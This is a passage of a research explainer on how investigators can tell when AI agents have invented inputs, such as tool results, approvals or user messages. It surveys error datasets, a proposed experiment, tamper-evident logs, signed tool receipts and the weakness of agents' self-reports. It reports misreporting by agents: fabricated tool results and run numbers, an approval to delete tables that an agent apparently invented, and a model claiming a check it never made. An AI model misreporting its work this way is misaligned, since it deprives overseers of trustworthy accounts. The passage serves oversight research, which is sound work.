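Researchers have also collected agent sessions and labelled the errors in them. These collections could supply both terms of the ratio if they recorded dates.

*AgentHallu*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), contains 693 sessions, 443 of them with a hallucination. Human annotators recorded whether each session had one, what kind it was, which step caused it and why. None of the labels concerns dates. One of the five categories, "human-interaction", covers hallucinations that come from what a real user says, not invented user messages. In the paper's example, a user wrongly told the agent that a bird was a king penguin, and the agent accepted this.

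Language models did poorly at finding these errors. GPT-5, the best of 13, scored 70.2% at telling whether a session contained a hallucination, where random guessing scores 48.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the responsible step, which it did 41.1% of the time. For errors in using tools, the five commercial models averaged 11.6%.

The task was harder in longer sessions. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of sessions with up to five steps, but only 23.9% with eleven or more. The average session in the collection has 7.6 steps, far fewer than an agent takes in a working day. The collection also leaves out sessions on which four models agreed about the error, so detectors would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

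The *HALUCHECK* dataset in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. It has 42,980 pairs of texts, one correct and one with errors added, and 15,034 of the pairs are agent sessions. To make each faulty session, a language model altered one of the agent's turns and adjusted the later ones to match. The alteration could be an unfounded assumption in a plan, a wrong tool call or a misread result. In one example, the agent reported 8 when a database had returned 5, so the error was about a real input rather than an invented one.

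The labels for agent sessions identify the altered turn and the kind of error, but not whether a date was wrong. The part of the collection based on encyclopedia articles does include altered dates, which Qiu and colleagues chose partly because language models often get dates and numbers wrong when they describe real people and things. That tendency makes wrong dates likely both in invented inputs and in an agent's accounts of genuine ones, so it doesn't show which of the two is more likely to contain them.

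The best detector correctly classified 72% of the English agent sessions and 65% of the Chinese ones. If a detector with 72% accuracy misses errors and raises false alarms at the same rate, its likelihood ratio is 72 ÷ 28, or about 2.6. An alarm from it would raise a 2% chance that a session contains an error to only 5%.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller collection, 225 human-reviewed sessions in which agents handled industrial maintenance, but its "referential" error label comes closest to describing an invented input. The label applies when an agent refers to a thing, an observation or an earlier result that hasn't yet appeared in the session. It would cover an approval that nobody gave, but also a mistaken name.

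Badave and colleagues also tested five simple signs that a session contained a hallucination. None of them was a date, and the one about whether the agents had worked in the right order referred to the order of tasks, not timestamps. The best sign was whether the reasoning was clear and justified. Given one session with a hallucination and one without, it would correctly pick out the one with the hallucination about 91% of the time, compared with 69% for the best classifier they trained.

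Cheng and colleagues used timestamps in their study of pauses in conversations, but it includes no invented inputs to compare with genuine ones.

### The missing experiment

A direct measurement would need sessions in which researchers know where every input came from. The software around the agent would log every message and tool result it sent to the agent, and keep this provenance record outside the model. Any input that the agent treated as received but that wasn't in the record would count as invented.

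The researchers would then vary three things.

| What varies | Versions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's result | Delivered or withheld, at random | Produces genuine and invented results in otherwise similar sessions |
| The current date | In the context or left out | Shows whether the agent copies a date or guesses it |
| Time since the training cutoff | For example, 3, 12 and 24 months | Shows whether invented details become more obviously out of date |

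Withholding results at random matters because, in ordinary use, agents may invent context more often in long sessions with failing tools. Those sessions probably also contain more wrong dates of every kind, so a simple comparison could make harmless date errors look like signs of invention.

The method Sethi and colleagues used would be a good starting point for a study of anachronisms. Their agent had to call the tool, the records were fictional, and retrying always gave the same useless result, so the model couldn't have found the right answer anywhere else. The missing result would also need to contain things that change with time, such as a date, a software version or an identifier that encodes its creation time.

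The failures would have to be silent, meaning that the tool reports success but returns no data, because a reported error would produce too few invented results to study. In one study, 8.1% of answers after silent failures were dishonest. At that rate, researchers would need to withhold about 3,700 results to get 300 dishonest answers, and not all of those would contain an invented result.

Invented user messages would need a separate test, such as one in which the agent asks for approval and the software keeps it running without a reply.

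The time since the cutoff is the hardest thing to vary. Researchers could change the date in the session, but they would also have to change every file, web page and log line the agent might read, and any mistake would itself be an anachronism. They could instead run several models with different cutoffs on the same day, but those models would differ in other ways too.

It would be easier to have a language model write the inventions, as Qiu and colleagues did with their altered sessions, but their results suggest that a sign that works on planted errors may not work on real ones. Across 14 models, the correlation between accuracy on their English agent sessions and accuracy on the naturally occurring errors in *AgentHallu* was only 0.17. That is too weak to distinguish from chance, though some other measures of performance agreed much better.

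Simulated tools might also affect how often agents invent things. In a small check of this, Gurram had four OpenAI models do the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The experiment on dates could include a similar comparison.

The genuine half of the sample would need to include slow clocks, old web pages, summaries and sessions left open overnight about as often as these occur in real work. If the researchers used only short sessions with accurate clocks and fresh pages, hardly any genuine input would contain a wrong date, and the ratio would come out far too high.

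Finally, people who didn't know which inputs were genuine would look for anachronisms, using a list of signs the researchers had fixed in advance. Two people should check each session independently. The annotators of *AgentHallu* at first agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. A language model would be a cheaper judge, but Badave and colleagues found only moderate agreement between their model and the human reviewers (0.456, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

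If *a* of *A* invented inputs and *g* of *G* genuine inputs show a sign, the estimated likelihood ratio is

(*a* / *A*) / (*g* / *G*)

The researchers would report the strength of the evidence separately for each sign and each kind of input, because an identifier that encodes a time may behave quite differently from a date in a message header.

### No false alarms in 300 checks

Suppose the study covers 300 genuine inputs and none contains an impossible identifier. Then *g* is 0 and the formula gives an infinite ratio, as if the sign were conclusive.

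It isn't, because a rare false alarm could easily fail to turn up in 300 tries. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about one in twenty. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out only when the result would have been less likely than that, so 300 clean checks are still compatible with a false alarm rate of just under 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

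The filter in *AgentAM* raised no false alarms in 29 legitimate answers, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. With the prompt that told the model to admit when it had no tools, the filter caught only 5% of the answers that failed to admit this. The false-alarm rate could be above or below 5%, so it is unclear whether an alarm under that prompt would be evidence for or against invention.

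The impossible identifier example assumed that 0.1% of genuine inputs contain one. To support that figure, an investigator would need to check about 3,000 genuine inputs without a false alarm. If they checked only 300 and found none, a cautious investigator would have to allow for a rate of 1%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 200 to 20 and the chance that the agent invented its context from 80% to 29%.

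Even these sample sizes are enough only if the inputs are independent. If all 300 came from ten sessions on computers with accurate clocks, we would learn little from them about what happens when a clock is wrong.

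## How can an investigator find out where an input came from?

An investigator who has the full log of a session may not need to estimate probabilities, because they can trace the disputed text to its source. In the made-up database session, the agent's notes dated the user's approval 9 November 2025, a year before the request. The wrong year is a reason to investigate, but the investigator mainly needs to know whether the user ever sent an approval.

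### From a suspicious date to a finding

1. Save the raw session log before doing anything else. If the session continues, compaction may replace the old messages with a summary. The best copy contains the exact text that the software sent to the model, including the role tags.
2. Find where the disputed text first appears. Search for its distinctive words as well as the date, because the agent may have added the date later.
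3. Check what kind of passage it is in. If the approval first appears in the agent's own notes or in a summary, the agent may have invented it. If it is in a user message, a person may have written it, but it could also be a tool result.
4. If the agent says the text came from a tool, use the identifier to match the result to its call, then read both. Wu Long, in *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, describes an agent that reported statistics from a script it had supposedly run. The tool call was real, but it had returned the error "python: command not found". The call's inputs matter too, since the agent that invented an email passed its own text through a real decoder.
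5. Search the outside source. For an approval, this might be the messaging service's own records. In Wu Long's case it was the disk, which didn't contain the script that the agent said it had saved.
6. Repeat the query without the agent, especially if the software cancelled any of the tool calls. A different answer today doesn't prove invention if the data could have changed since.
7. Test the innocent explanations, such as a slow clock or a late log entry, against the server's other records.

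Assuming the log and the messaging service's records are complete, the agent invented the approval if it first appears in the agent's own output, no earlier input contains it in any wording, and the service has no record of it. If the service has an approval from that afternoon, the agent only got the year wrong. If the log contains a user message that the service never carried, the software around the agent may have created it, or an outsider may have planted it.

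### The agent that ran for 58 seconds

Remediate Labs' *My Agent Ran for 58 Seconds and Made Up Every Number* describes an agent for diagnosing failed builds, the automatic runs that assemble and test a program after each change. The agent was supposed to list a project's recent runs, fetch their logs and explain what had gone wrong. When its developer tried it on actions/runner, a popular public GitHub project, it called no tools but still produced a detailed report with run numbers, branch names, timestamps and a confident diagnosis.

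The developer found this in Langfuse, a program that records an agent's work as timed entries called spans. Each tool call should have its own span, but this run had only one, for the agent as a whole. The developer now checks four signals before reading an agent's answer.

| Signal | Healthy run | Warning sign | This run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans | Several | One | One |
| Iterations (rounds of the agent's loop) | 4 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
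| Duration | 0.5 to 60 seconds | 2 to 5 milliseconds, or 58 seconds with one iteration | 58 seconds |
| Answer | Cites specific tool results | Gives specific data with no source | Run numbers, branch names and timestamps with no source |

Only the duration concerns time, and 58 seconds is within the healthy range. It looked wrong only because there was a single iteration, which meant the model had spent the whole time writing one long answer. The developer also lists the report's timestamps among the things the model couldn't have known, but doesn't quote them or describe any as impossible.

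Here the procedure traces the run numbers fairly clearly to the model. They first appear in the agent's answer, no tool result could have supplied them, and they differ from the number the developer had asked about. Looking them up on GitHub would have shown whether they were real runs that the model remembered from its training data, but the developer doesn't mention doing so.

The main innocent explanation is that the agent did call its tools and Langfuse failed to record the calls. This is unlikely, because Langfuse recorded three tool calls in a later run, after the developer rewrote the prompt. The original prompt suggested tool calls but let the agent answer whenever it had "enough information", whereas the new prompt made the calls compulsory.

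The developer's final checklist also includes a check that the answer cites specific data, and a vague answer counts as made up. The false report would have passed that check because it was full of such data.

### What makes a record trustworthy

The Langfuse trace was useful because the agent had not written it. A provenance record has the same advantage because software outside the model keeps it. To be good evidence, the record should also be hard to alter, and each entry should be linked to a message the software delivered.

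*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a separate program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program records each call's identifier, inputs and time, along with a hash of the output (a short code calculated from the output that changes if the output does). It signs every entry with a secret key the agent never receives. It also records whether the call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran, so an investigator can tell a real empty result from a call the tool rejected. In a test with ten calls for each of these four outcomes, all 40 entries passed verification.

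To protect the order of the entries, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, store in each entry *e*ₙ a hash of the one before it:

*p*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *p*ₙ is the stored value. If someone changes the date of an approval in entry 40, the hash of that entry no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. Someone who controlled the whole computer could recalculate every later hash, so the system also publishes a hash at intervals on a public blockchain, where nobody can quietly replace it. In tests on simulated sessions, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry.

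These protections apply only to what the recorder receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't guarantee a complete log. Maxwell's program can also miss actions if the agent can run commands without going through it, and it will record any false answer a tool returns. If some messages can reach the agent without passing through the recorder, a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented anything.

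An entry can also be genuine but belong to something else. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation and a valid log may come from different runs, or from different versions of a source. Their design therefore ties each claim to the exact passage that supports it and to the steps that produced it. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved the action, when, and what request that person saw. In the database session, this record would let an investigator distinguish permission to delete these forty tables from permission for a different clean-up the year before.

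*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. But the paper warns that a full log may contain personal data and the agent's reasoning, which makes it valuable to thieves.

Checking an agent's words against a good record is harder than keeping the record. Maxwell also built an automatic check to flag answers that claimed an action had succeeded without support from the record. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 answers with unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 13 of the other 34. It was therefore only about 2.5 times as likely to flag an unsupported answer as a supported one, so a person still needs to read the entries.

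### Values that a model cannot guess

A tool can also return something that the model could not have produced from memory. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the software running the tools should issue a signed receipt for every call. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* describes a working version, which adds a code to each tool result:

receipt code = HMAC-SHA256(key, tool name + inputs + result + time)

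HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function, and nobody can feasibly calculate its output without the secret key. The documentation's sample receipt contains the time 1774608496 (27 March 2026, 10:48:16 UTC) followed by a 43-character code. A model could easily write a believable time, but it has practically no chance of guessing the code. If it copied a real receipt onto an invented result, the check would fail, because the code depends on the result.

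An investigator can't check any of these receipts made before ZeroClaw's last restart, because the software makes a new key each time it restarts and never saves the old one. The receipts also cover only tool calls, so they can't show whether a user sent a message.

DataRobot's *Tool Grounding* uses a simpler method to test agents. A tester plants a unique value in a database, asks a question that requires it, and checks whether the value appears in the answer. DataRobot calls this "un-fakeable proof" that the agent used its tool, but a short value can match by accident. The published code looks for the value anywhere in the answer, so a planted "12" would match the year 2012. A long random value avoids this problem, but a match is still proof only if the agent couldn't have found the value anywhere else.

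Even then, the value proves only that the agent received that piece of data. DataRobot's code ignores the rest of the answer, so an agent could copy a planted order number and make up the delivery date beside it. A real tool call doesn't prove that the answer is honest either. When Sethi and colleagues repeated their test of failing tools with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, 24.7% of the answers were dishonest, and an investigator who checked only for a tool call would have accepted them all because each followed one.

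Basu's system compares the answer with counts, names and dates from the tool's output. In a test with planted errors, it caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. None of the six kinds of planted error was specifically a wrong date. Basu also notes that real errors may be subtler than the planted ones.

### When only a summary survives

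Without the original log, an investigator can't find where the text first appeared, but can still check the claims in the summary. When nobody has recorded an agent's tool calls, Basu suggests fetching every cited link again, redoing the calculations, consulting independent sources, and checking the answer's format and dates. A news article with a future date would fail the date check. Fetching the links again caught 78.4% of the invented links.

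In the database session, the user's sent messages might contain the approval. The database may also have a log showing when the deletions happened, and any approval that authorised them must have come before then. Exact identifiers in the summary are worth checking first, because they lead to particular records and, as Min and Chen found, usually have a source. If the user doesn't remember giving approval and no other records survive, the investigator may have to report that the approval's origin is unknown.

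### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

An agent may confess to something that never happened. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which the writer complained that ChatGPT had advised a company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained its reasoning, although it had given no such advice. It did the same for a believable complaint about when to plant radishes.

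Denials are unreliable too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written the assistant's messages in earlier coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of its own successful sessions. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written the messages if the session had succeeded. But when the researchers replaced single replies in ordinary conversations, Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at detecting the change. Its answer could therefore be informative for ordinary conversations but nearly worthless for coding sessions.

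The agent may even be more confident when it is wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested four families of open models and found that they reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Someone given one of each who chose the more confident answer would have been right only 28–36% of the time.

An agent may also invent a check in its written reasoning. In *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a small set of tests, Qwen3 was asked for Apple's stock price but had no tools. It wrote in its reasoning that it had checked for a stock price tool and found one, then gave a price of $193.67.

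Training can make self-reports more useful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that the company rewarded for honestly reporting its own failures. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Most of these cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An agent that takes an invented approval for a real one doesn't realise its mistake either, so it may not report it.

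A lie detector wouldn't reliably show where an input came from. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to deny hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations. Three automatic detectors scored only 50–65% on these models, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect detector would miss an invented approval if the agent believed it was real, because the agent wouldn't be lying.

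The agent's answer can still provide a lead. If the agent names the file or message where it supposedly read the approval, the investigator can open that file or search for that message.
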